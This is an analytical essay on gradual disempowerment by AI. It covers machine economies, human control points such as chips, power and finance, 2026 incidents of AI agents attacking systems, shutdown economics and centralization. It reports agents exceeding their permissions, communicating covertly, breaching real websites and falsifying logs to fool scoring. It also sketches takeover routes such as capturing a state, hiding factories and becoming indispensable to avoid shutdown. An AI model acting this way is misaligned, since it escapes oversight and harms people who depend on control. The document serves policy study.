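The example also assumes a fixed number of machines. If machines are scarce, it is worth paying people to do some tasks so that the machines can do others. *What about the horses*, a forum post, points out that the usual theory assumes a fixed number of workers, and that this assumption fails when one kind of worker is much easier to multiply than the other. Horses did well for a while after the first railways, because trains made their work more productive. Then engines took over that work too. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules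 around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, although horses could still do all their old work.

People on low wages might be unable to afford food and housing even if automated factories made clothes and furniture very cheap. Food and housing need land, which factories can't make, and machines need land and energy too. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. If the owners of machines would pay $15,000 a year for a hectare to cover with solar panels or factories, the land that feeds one person would cost $3,000 a year. That is more than the $2,500 someone would earn by working 2,000 hours a year at $1.25 an hour.

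American cropland now rents for about $400 a hectare, so its rent would have to rise nearly fortyfold to reach this point. That would take an enormous machine economy, but at the growth rates Binder calculates, it might arrive within years. Comparative advantage would not help people who had lost their land this way, because the cook in the example can refuse a bad price only with a kitchen to work in and food to cook.

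### Owning the machines

Unlike horses, people can own things. Anyone with a hectare of farmland would do very well if its rent rose to $15,000. Many retired people already live comfortably on savings, pensions and investments, and perhaps everyone could do the same if people owned the AI companies.

The most obvious difficulty is that most people own very little. The poorest half of the world's people hold about 2 percent of its wealth. A broad index fund would give small savers a share in listed companies, but a new industry might develop in private companies or in a few foreign countries that their funds don't cover.

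Large shareholders might not keep control either. Kulveit and colleagues draw on AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital would not prevent disempowerment. Most of England's landed aristocrats, for example, kept their estates through the Industrial Revolution, and some grew much richer from coal and city rents, but industrialists and financiers gradually took over running the country. Shareholders who didn't understand what their AI managers were doing might likewise receive dividends for years without directing anything.

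Competition probably wouldn't eliminate companies that paid dividends, although some people fear that companies that reinvested everything would outgrow them. If one company's capital grows by 40 percent a year and another's by 39 percent because it spends 1 percent of its capital on people, the first will be only 15 percent larger after 20 years and about twice as large after a century. If a machine economy were anywhere near as productive as Binder expects, 1 percent of its capital would soon support everyone in luxury. The cost of supporting people is therefore a weak reason to expect disaster. Waiting for people to make decisions would slow a company's growth much more, so competition is more likely to remove people's control than their income. They would then have to trust companies they no longer controlled to keep paying them.

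### Property law and English enclosure

Courts might not protect human owners as they expect, even if property law survives. AIs that traded with one another would need property law too, and might hesitate to weaken it by robbing people. But the law can change without anyone abolishing it. Enclosure in England, for example, ended many villagers' rights to use common land.

Before enclosure, villagers grew food and grazed animals on land over which many people had rights. *Enclosing the English Commons*, an Oxford case study, reports that afterwards single owners controlled more than half of England's land, and other inhabitants had at most a right to walk across it. Some enclosures were private agreements. For others, the main landowners in a parish petitioned Parliament, where landowners held most of the seats, and Parliament appointed commissioners to survey and divide the land. Cottagers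 who had grazed a cow by custom but had no legal title often received nothing. Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, and people who resisted enclosure faced courts and soldiers.

Enclosure also has defenders, who accept that villagers lost something that mattered to them but argue that their descendants gained more. Enclosure probably helped farmers produce more food, and Britain industrialized soon after the busiest period of parliamentary enclosure began. Output grew much faster than wages for about half a century, but most workers eventually became far better off than their ancestors on the commons.

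That recovery is a poor guide to an automated economy, because factories needed workers. The descendants of people who had lost the commons could strike, and later vote, so employers and politicians could not ignore them. If machines also did the new work, people displaced by AI would have no similar new source of leverage. The total could still look like progress if a trillion AIs and a few people gained while almost everyone else lost.

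Enclosure took place within a single society, but Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, through technological disruption and the loss of their culture. His milder example is the samurai, whose skill with a sword counted for little once conscripted peasants had rifles. The colonial comparison helps show the despair and loss of purpose that can follow when a society's skills stop mattering. It explains how people lose power better in some cases than in others. Spain depended on native labour in Peru for centuries, and Carvalho expects AI to end that kind of dependence. The Comanches are a closer parallel because settlers in Texas had almost no use for their labour. But soldiers removed the Comanches, whereas Carvalho mostly has in mind an elite that abandons people it no longer needs.

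### Taxing the machines

Democracies could tax AI companies and share the money with citizens. Even a small tax on a vastly larger economy would pay for a generous income, and most voters would presumably support it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state. Citizens would depend on the state for everything, but the state would need very little from them, so their income would be safe only as long as those in charge were willing to pay it.

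Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has saved much of the revenue for its citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. These two examples suggest that people can share in wealth they did not work for if they have strong institutions before the money arrives. But Norwegians still pay taxes, staff their government and serve in their army, and no country has yet tried to remain a democracy after it stopped needing its citizens for any of these.

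Voters therefore have more bargaining power while they still have jobs. They could use it now to give everyone a stake in AI companies or to add a right to income to the constitution. Carvalho expects that by the time voters need the money, AI companies will be powerful enough to punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which would hurt it much as a national strike would.

### Whether AIs would rather trade than fight

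AIs might avoid attacking people because war destroys factories and is hard to predict. An AI that wanted someone's land might find it cheaper to buy it than to fight for it.

This is a good reason to doubt that a prosperous machine economy would attack people without provocation. But people with nothing left to sell would have less protection, as native societies without furs or hides discovered in colonial North America. Selling land brings in money only once, and afterward the buyer no longer needs the seller's goodwill. In the accounts by Critch and Krueger, people die without any conflict because the machines pollute the air or outbid them for water, which AIs that prefer trade to war could still do. People would be safe only if they kept something of lasting value, or if the AIs valued them for reasons unrelated to trade.

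### Whether people would let it happen

Critics of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis doubt that people would put up with it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the hypothesis's proponents describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow them down. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and then organize. AI might divide societies between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a resistance of people who have lost their jobs or independence. Many in the resistance would be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier displaced workers.

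Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds across regions. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the country's economy, so he finds a single worldwide slide into disempowerment implausible. He uses historical comparisons to illustrate how people respond to disruption, and he does not estimate the probability of a revolt.

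Jedlička's examples show that resistance is likely, but they give less reason to expect it to work. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The government sent troops against both movements, and Jedlička accepts that their direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood writers had more success in 2023, when they went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed them to write. A revolt would be most likely to succeed while companies still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues assume that a state with automated security forces could suppress a later revolt.

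*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, guesses that this kind of disaster is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that society could deal with many of the problems as they appeared. It also disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AIs that shared their aims might govern better and give them more real control over their lives.

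That would be true of AIs that wanted what was good for people in general, but it is less clear for AIs that merely do what their developers and users ask. Such an AI might accurately tell citizens that they were losing control of their government, then decline to help them overturn it. People could also each have an honest adviser and still be unable to make a binding agreement with one another. Good advice makes gradual disempowerment less likely, since people would at least understand what was happening, but it does not replace the leverage they had lost.

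### Bypass or slow capture

In most of these accounts, parliaments still meet and companies still have boards, so it is not obvious that AI has bypassed them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) cites three ways, described by the philosopher Adam Bales, in which AI could disempower people. AIs could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Capture usually leads to domination, because the captor gives orders through the institution. The production web disenfranchises people and later incapacitates them without ever giving them orders.

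Whether this counts as a bypass depends on what would happen if the human institution disappeared. If Parliament dissolved itself, the companies in the production web would go on mining and building. They don't rely on its authority, so they have bypassed it. In a different hypothetical case, AIs set taxes, award benefits and direct the police while ministers sign whatever the AIs recommend. Those AIs would lose most of their power if citizens and officials stopped recognizing the government. This is slow capture because the AIs are ruling through an existing institution, even though no AI seized anything.

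Slow capture would probably come before the production web, because it requires only software that does official work well and ministers who want to save money, whereas the production web requires an industry that can run without people. A government run by AIs could later license mines, lend money and overrule neighbours' objections, which would help build an economy that eventually makes that government irrelevant.

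During slow capture, people would still have the legal power to take decisions back. If they could no longer use that power, they would still be disempowered as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the term. A finance ministry that had dismissed its tax inspectors could cancel its AI contract at any time, but it could not then collect taxes. The longer it had relied on the AI, the fewer people it could find who remembered how to collect them.

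## Detecting and stopping a machine economy while it is small

People could stop a machine economy with the least disruption at the beginning, when they could still manage without it, but that is also when they would find it hardest to notice. The AI building it could hide the economy while it was small but couldn't defend it yet. As the economy grew, it would be visible for years before the AI could defend it.

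Electricity use gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. The world generates about 3,600 gigawatts on average. If a machine economy used electricity in proportion to its output, one with 0.01 percent of world output would need about 360 megawatts, as much as a large data center, and could pass for one. After almost seven years of doubling annually, it would reach 1 percent and need 36 gigawatts, about as much as Britain. Nobody could overlook that much electricity use, and the rest of the world economy would still be 99 times as large.

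### Why ordinary industry is hard to hide

Some accounts of AI takeover avoid this problem by supposing that the AI invents nanotechnology like the self-copying machines Cotra imagines. These could multiply unseen within weeks, work without people and strike everywhere at once. Without such machines, an AI would need mines, chip plants and robots. Other countries could see these being built, then bomb them, sabotage them or cut off their power. Delay would also give competing AIs time to catch up.

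One proposed solution is for the AI to first take over a single country, rule it secretly through a human figurehead, and build a robotic industry there, mostly underground, in about a year. The industry would eventually have to rival the whole world economy and include enough hidden data centers to survive retaliation. A year seems far too short, since even Binder's most optimistic doubling time of four months allows only three doublings. Underground factories also cannot use sunlight, and nearly all the electricity they consume turns into heat that must be removed.

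This plan also no longer bypasses existing institutions, because the AI has to capture a state before it can build. It needs that state's borders, police and official secrecy to protect its factories.

Iraq's nuclear program is a partial precedent for stopping a machine economy early. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret at scattered sites, and inspectors learned the extent of the program only after the Gulf War of 1991. Bombing a conspicuous building worked, but it also gave Iraq a reason to hide later ones, which it could do because it was a state.

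### Growing in the open

An AI might not need to hide its industry if people profited from it. If the AI developed a data center that robots could maintain, companies would gladly buy one, supply parts and do the work the robots could not. An AI-run investment fund might buy companies and hand their decisions to AI. If the companies' share prices then rose, few legislators would want to intervene.

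Nuclear-armed countries would act to stop an AI from taking over one of their neighbours only if they knew it was happening. A factory full of robots looks the same whatever the AI running it intends, and running the factory well is not evidence that the AI has good intentions. Governments might also hesitate to give up AI themselves, for fear of falling behind countries that kept using it.

Growing in the open works for the AI only as long as people misunderstand its goals. Its suppliers would know where its factories were and what they needed, so if people became suspicious, they could stop many of the deliveries.

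### Where people could intervene

A machine economy depends on several things that people control, and some of them are in very few hands.

| Point of control | Who holds it in 2026 | How quickly it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Taiwan's TSMC makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced ones | Growth slows within months, but installed chips keep running for years |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | Years if it stops selling new machines, sooner if it also stops servicing old ones |
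| Electricity | Thousands of utilities and grid operators, but usually only one at a given site | Minutes at a known site without its own generators |
| Land | Millions of owners, and local governments that issue permits | Months or years |
| Finance | A few large banks and card networks for most international payments | Hours or days once officials identify an account |
| Company law | Registries and courts in every country | Days for an emergency order, years for a disputed case |
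| Force | The police and army of each country | Hours at home, but it may mean war abroad |

Chips are the most concentrated of these inputs. Google designs its own AI chips, but Cotra points out that TSMC still has to manufacture them. A decision by TSMC or the Taiwanese government could therefore slow every machine economy at once. It would also slow every ordinary AI company, so both would be reluctant to make it. An AI might eventually make its own chips, but it would need the unwritten knowledge of the people who run today's plants.

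Smuggling weakens control over chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. That was enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. At about a kilowatt each, the chips would draw about 450 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. They would be easy to find at a single site, but much harder to find if spread across a hundred ordinary data centers. An AI working alone would probably obtain far fewer chips, because the smugglers had buyers with money and a large country to hide in.

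Utilities can act faster than chipmakers. A 2025 Texas law requires very large new electricity users, including data centers, to accept disconnection when the grid is about to fail. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, but it means some of the switches for cutting power to data centers already exist. But data centers have backup generators, usually with fuel for a day or two, and some now run permanently on their own gas turbines. Shutting those down would also require cutting off their gas. And if an AI rents space on thousands of servers, cutting their power would disconnect all the other customers too.

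Governments can freeze money quickly when they know whose it is. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. An AI that used accounts in the names of employees or companies would be harder to find, and no bank can freeze Bitcoin. The British government can also ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest, and the court can put a liquidator in charge within days, but the AI could restart its business under another name in another country.

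Most of these measures require officials to know which building, account or company to act against. Restricting the supply of new chips does not, but it affects everyone.

### Legal powers in 2026

The European Union has given its executive, the European Commission, the clearest powers over AI models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the company behind it to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

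These powers work best against a company that wants European customers, and an AI that sold nothing in Europe would lose little from a ban there. The act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Since 2022, American export controls have required licenses to send the most advanced chips to China, but they do not restrict a data center in Texas. The Communications Act would let the president close communications networks during war or under threat of war, but no president has used it to shut down the internet.

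As of mid-November 2026, the United States had no general law requiring AI chips to report their location. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of checking whether chips had gone to a forbidden destination. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), negotiators were considering including the act in the annual defence bill, and the government would have up to a year after it became law to impose the requirement. Possible methods include inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips themselves.

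A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is not in a distant country, but it doesn't identify the building.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of the chip designer Nvidia told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that tracking was feasible, but put nothing in writing. Rehman sensibly argues that inspections should be unannounced. The bill requires only that they be "periodic", so a smuggler might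 have time to move the chips.

Even a perfect tracking system would show only where a chip was. It would not detect an AI misusing its developer's own data center, because the chips would be where they should be.

### How long people took to notice the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into or misused computer systems without their developers' approval. These cases are the best evidence so far of how quickly companies and governments notice such behavior.

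The largest incident began with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt visited the company for METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and wanted to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. One agent did much of the coordinating and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

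OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to recognize the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around May 26. On June 27 an alert led investigators to a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after agents overloaded an internal service, investigators found that agents had gained control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and restricted what agents could do. But the incident managers did not realize how significant the messages were, and testing resumed on July 7. Agents set up a new message board the next day.

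The attack on Hugging Face was most intense from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's data was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. This was almost eight weeks after one of its teams first saw the messages.

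Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website on June 19 while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents released in parliament.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent obtained non-public data from a portal for Medicare statistics | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI had recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
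| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for reporting security problems | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirmed that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
| September 19 | Word had reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had obtained patients' records or kept access to the system. The breach still led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an AI safety law that ministers want to introduce in 2027. Most of the delay was at OpenAI, but the government also took nine days to pass a warning from an inbox to its leaders.

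Anthropic also found some of its incidents by searching old records. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review found three Anthropic models had broken into systems at three organizations. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

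Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less serious cases. Among other things, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact, and it informed the White House and each agency. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7.

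These delays look bad for a plan that relies on catching a misaligned AI early. In several cases the evidence was already in the company's records, but nobody had looked for it. Hugging Face did notice the intrusion into its systems, but it didn't identify the culprit until OpenAI came forward.

But none of these agents built a lasting independent operation. They ran on their developers' computers, and activity on the message board fell sharply once many of the runs ended. They had no income, factories or chips of their own, so the incidents cannot show whether a machine economy would survive an attempt to stop it. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards for the Hugging Face tests, and thinks its product safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A factory would also leave evidence outside the developer's computer logs, because it would need deliveries, building permits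 and a power supply.

The incidents also can't show how many similar cases remain undiscovered. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record. They were trying to fool the automatic scoring, but the same methods could mislead a person reading the logs. The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI tools that were often wrong.

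Cotra (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to deceive people. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that companies had reported six months earlier to an AI takeover. In August she expected that within six months the best agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such agents could influence how the company trained its next models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.

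Cotra's estimate is a personal judgement about a trend with very few data points. One reader suggested that the agents were trying too hard to complete their task, which would also explain most of what they did. But if Cotra is right, the concentrated chip supply would not help much at first, because the company would be buying the chips. The European Commission's power to withdraw a product might not help either, since an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the Hugging Face attack.

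### When a shutdown costs too much

People might find a dangerous AI, have the legal power to stop it, and still decide not to. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that an AI is attempting a takeover. A takeover would do harm H, and shutting the AI down would prevent it at a cost of C. A shutdown is then worthwhile if

p > C / H

If an AI could do 1,000 times as much harm as shutting it down would, a 0.1 percent chance of that harm is enough to justify a shutdown. If society comes to depend on the AI and a shutdown becomes a hundred times more harmful, the threshold rises to 10 percent. A misaligned AI could therefore protect itself by being useful, without resisting anyone. The calculation also assumes that officials weigh both harms fairly, but they may not, because the harm from a shutdown is immediate and they would get the blame for a false alarm.

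On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue, even though stopping it would have caused very little disruption. They presumably saw a technical problem rather than a threat. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after the summer's incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some training and cybersecurity tests for a time. Pausing tests mostly inconveniences the company, whereas switching off a model that hospitals and banks rely on would hurt many other people.

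A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gave some idea of that disruption in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows, which grounded thousands of flights and made hospitals postpone operations. Most organizations recovered within days because they only had to repair their computers. A company that had replaced its staff with AI would also have to find and train people to do the AI's work.

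Germany faced a comparable decision after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It had bought about 55 percent of its imported gas from Russia the year before. A group of economists estimated that stopping these imports would reduce Germany's output by 0.5 to 3 percent. The government could close the pipelines at any time, but it considered the risk to industry too great. By September, Russia had cut off most of the gas itself. Germany found other suppliers, used less gas and avoided a deep recession, so the loss its government had been unwilling to accept turned out to be bearable.

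Germany could replace Russian gas because other countries had gas to sell. Similarly, a government could more easily switch off one company's AI if another company's AI could take over the work, provided the second AI was not also misaligned. The government could also keep some trained staff and practise working without AI for a day or two. This would cost money every year, and competitors that skipped the practice would look more efficient until they had to work without AI.

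## When centralization still matters

A government can switch off one company's AI more easily if another company can take over the work, so it seems to matter how concentrated the supply of AI is. But if a misaligned AI could build its own economy, release diseases or outcompete people, one might conclude that centralization makes no difference. That conclusion follows from three premises:

1. A misaligned AI could prevail over humanity without capturing any existing institution.
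2. If an AI does not need to capture institutions, capturing them gives it no advantage.
3. Centralization affects an AI's prospects only by making institutions easier or more rewarding to capture.

Some future AI could probably take over without capturing any existing institutions, but today's AIs still depend on people for chips, electricity and most physical work. While that lasts, an AI would have to capture some institutions to take over, so it matters how easy they are to capture. The other two premises are weak even for a much more capable AI.

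### Why an unnecessary capture could still help

Even if an AI could take over without capturing existing institutions, being able to capture them easily would still help it. The argument goes wrong mainly by concluding that capture gives no advantage because it isn't necessary.

Suppose an AI tries to take over once by a bypass route and once by capturing a government, and the two attempts succeed or fail independently. The table compares two societies, one in which capture has a 10 percent chance of working and a more centralized one in which it has a 50 percent chance.

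| Chance that the bypass route works | Total chance of takeover if capture is hard | Total chance of takeover if capture is easy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 97.5% |

These numbers are invented, and in practice a failed attempt of one kind would probably make people more alert to the other. The example still shows that centralization stops mattering only when bypassing institutions is almost certain to work.

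Capture can also save time. An AI economy that started with 0.01 percent of world output and doubled every year could catch up with a slow-growing world in about 14 years. If it first captured a country with 1 percent of world output, about as much as the Netherlands produces, it could catch up in about seven years, plus however long it took to automate the country's industry. The seven years saved would be the ones when its economy was smallest and easiest to destroy.

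Computing power is even more concentrated than output. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, an average of 14 percent each, up from a combined 63 percent in early 2024. An escaped AI renting servers with its own earnings would struggle to reach 1 percent, so gaining control of any one of these companies would greatly increase its share.

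Besides capture, centralization affects how well people can defend themselves and how easily an AI can use a bypass route. These effects differ a good deal from route to route.

### Who can permit a parallel economy

A parallel economy needs someone to grant it land, power and permits. Binder doubts that governments could keep refusing, and concludes that someone would agree. Even if the United States and China both gave up automated industry, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI to run them.

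A simple calculation supports him. If each of about 195 countries had an independent 1 percent chance of agreeing in a given year, the chance that at least one would agree would be about 86 percent. A single world authority with the same 1 percent chance would almost certainly refuse. But if it did agree, it would do so for the whole world, and no independent country would be left to object or prepare its defences. An AI could also concentrate all its lobbying on that authority, which might soon raise the chance above 1 percent.

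Because there are many countries, the AI is likely to find one that will host it, but that country may be small, and its neighbours can watch what happens there. A small country can license a robot factory, but it would have trouble getting chips, because it can't make them itself and the few governments with authority over the leading chipmakers could forbid sales to it. Concentrated chipmaking therefore partly makes up for the lack of a world government, as long as those governments agree on which countries to refuse.

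### Travel hubs and emergency powers in an epidemic

Crowded cities and busy airports speed up an epidemic under any form of government, although airports are also good places to look for a new disease.

Central government matters more for responding to an outbreak. If infections double every three days, a government that acts 12 days sooner faces a sixteenth as many cases. A national authority can close borders, share out scarce respirators and order vaccines in bulk, while fifty separate governments might spend those 12 days arguing. However, a national authority can also make the same mistake across the whole country.

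Vitalik Buterin is mainly concerned that an AI could subvert a central defence and use it to attack. He notes that some countries have tightly centralized police forces and others have local ones, and that governments could "get lazy" and all rely on a single security contractor. He would rather make people hard to harm than have one powerful authority hunt down every attacker, which he describes as armouring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees in principle but thinks there is sometimes no choice but to rely on a central authority. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it would not be practical for everyone to wear body armour.

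Buterin has the stronger argument on disease, since filters and respirators are practical defences that each town can install for itself. Vaccines are harder to decentralize. Today's vaccines come from a few large plants, though he hopes that new ways of strengthening the immune system will be easy to make locally.

Centralization also affects what happens after a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures if one leaves survivors with the knowledge and organization to rebuild. The paper expresses the risk that a catastrophe leads to a permanent loss as

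risk = p × (1 − Q)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. Suppose that p is 10 percent and Q is 90 percent, so the risk is 1 percent. A country centralizes its laboratories, medical stockpiles and emergency command, which halves p to 5 percent. But if losing that one center would leave survivors much less able to recover, and Q falls to 70 percent, the risk rises to 1.5 percent. Centralization can thus make a disaster less likely and still make humanity less safe.

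### Stopping a race

Central authority has its clearest advantage in restraining competition. No company can safely slow down alone, but a rule that binds them all would let them slow down together. Some people in the industry want such a rule. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

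Delaying superintelligence might not require a world government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the computation used to train an AI, track chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

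In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the takeover scenario Buterin was replying to, *AI 2027*, published a plan called *AI 2040*. In the plan, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

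Under this plan, each country would regulate its own companies and check what the others were doing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this as feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare to one another. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The group puts the chance that anything like the plan happens at only 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it did.

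The plan spreads political authority among several governments but relies on computing power being concentrated, because nobody could verify much if the same chips were scattered across millions of homes and offices.

An AI would have reason to capture a body with the power to stop every AI project, because it could then shut down its rivals and exempt itself. The campaign group PauseAI wants a global authority of roughly this kind, and concedes that such an authority might make takeover risks worse. Requiring several governments to check one another reduces this danger, because the AI would have to deceive or control all of them.

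Limits on new models would also not stop companies from replacing people with existing ones. The AI Futures Project expects that even if AI abilities were frozen at today's level, AI would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the governments enforcing the limits might also be growing less dependent on their citizens.

### Government, infrastructure and the AI supply chain

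A "centralized" society may be one with a powerful central government, one where everyone relies on the same infrastructure, or one where a few companies supply the AI. Reducing one kind of centralization can make people safer, while reducing another can put them in more danger.

Suppose a country tries to protect itself from misaligned AI by decentralizing everything. It gives provinces control of their own police, so an AI has to capture many forces instead of one. It divides its electricity grid, which limits the blackout a single attack can cause, but officials who want to cut power to an AI's data centers have to find and persuade more operators. It also helps a hundred companies learn to make advanced chips. This would increase competition, but it would also make it harder to deny chips to an AI, because the AI would need only one company to sell to it.

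In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that large international networks tend to develop a few heavily connected hubs, which governments can use against each other. Many scholars had expected globalization to disperse power, because every country would depend on many others. According to Farrell and Newman, a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

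When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in the United States. The penalties mattered to those firms because so much of world finance depends on the country.

Power over a hub also depends on the law. Farrell and Newman found that the United States, with its allies' agreement, could monitor the messages banks use to arrange international payments and exclude a country from the system. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. An AI that captured the American government would therefore gain a great deal of information at once, but it would still need European cooperation to exclude an enemy from the payment messaging system.

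Whether a chokepoint favors people or AI depends on who controls it. TSMC's dominance in chipmaking protects people as long as they decide who gets the chips, but a misaligned AI that made those decisions could use it against them. Splitting up authority over a chokepoint can be safer than splitting up the chokepoint itself. If several independent governments each had to approve new exports of chipmaking machines, an AI would have to win over all of them to get an export approved. But the same arrangement would work badly for a decision to shut an AI down, because any one government could block it.

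### One AI project or many

Some American proposals would merge the leading AI companies into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it very unclear whether this would be good. A single project would not have to compete with other Western companies, so it could spend more time on safety. It would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more attractive target. China might respond by speeding up. A merger would also reduce competition, which sometimes improves safety because companies examine each other's products and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

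Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would leave few outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project could have internal checks and balances, but it would be easier to abandon those than to get rid of competitors. The project would also work closely with the government, so a misaligned AI that gained control of one would be well placed to influence the other.

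Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought note, later said that Buterin's case for defence strengthens the argument against merging, because one company might make its AI safe even if the others failed. How much this helps depends on how independent the companies' failures are. Suppose any one project has an 80 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI. With ten companies whose results are independent, the chance that none produces an aligned AI is about 11 percent. If the ten always succeed or fail together, it is 80 percent, the same as with a single project.

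In the same discussion, Abram Demski thought different companies' AIs might well fail together, since even hundreds of companies would train them on similar data with similar methods. An aligned AI would also have to be capable enough to affect the outcome. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than that.

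Several misaligned AIs might not restrain one another either. Lukas Finnveden suggested that they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter replied that one of them might do better by siding with people against the rest, in return for perhaps 80 percent of all future resources. The objection was that people could not enforce such a bargain, or even check that the AI meant to keep it.

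Even if people start with many separate AIs, they might not end up with many. Growiec and Prettner describe AI takeover as "a strong force toward the centralization of decision-making". Unlike a talented manager's brain, software can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, so one AI can run on all the hardware available to it. If several AIs compete, small differences in ability may grow as the better ones obtain more computers and improve themselves, until one dominates. Growiec and Prettner add that a lasting balance among several AIs would not be good for people either.

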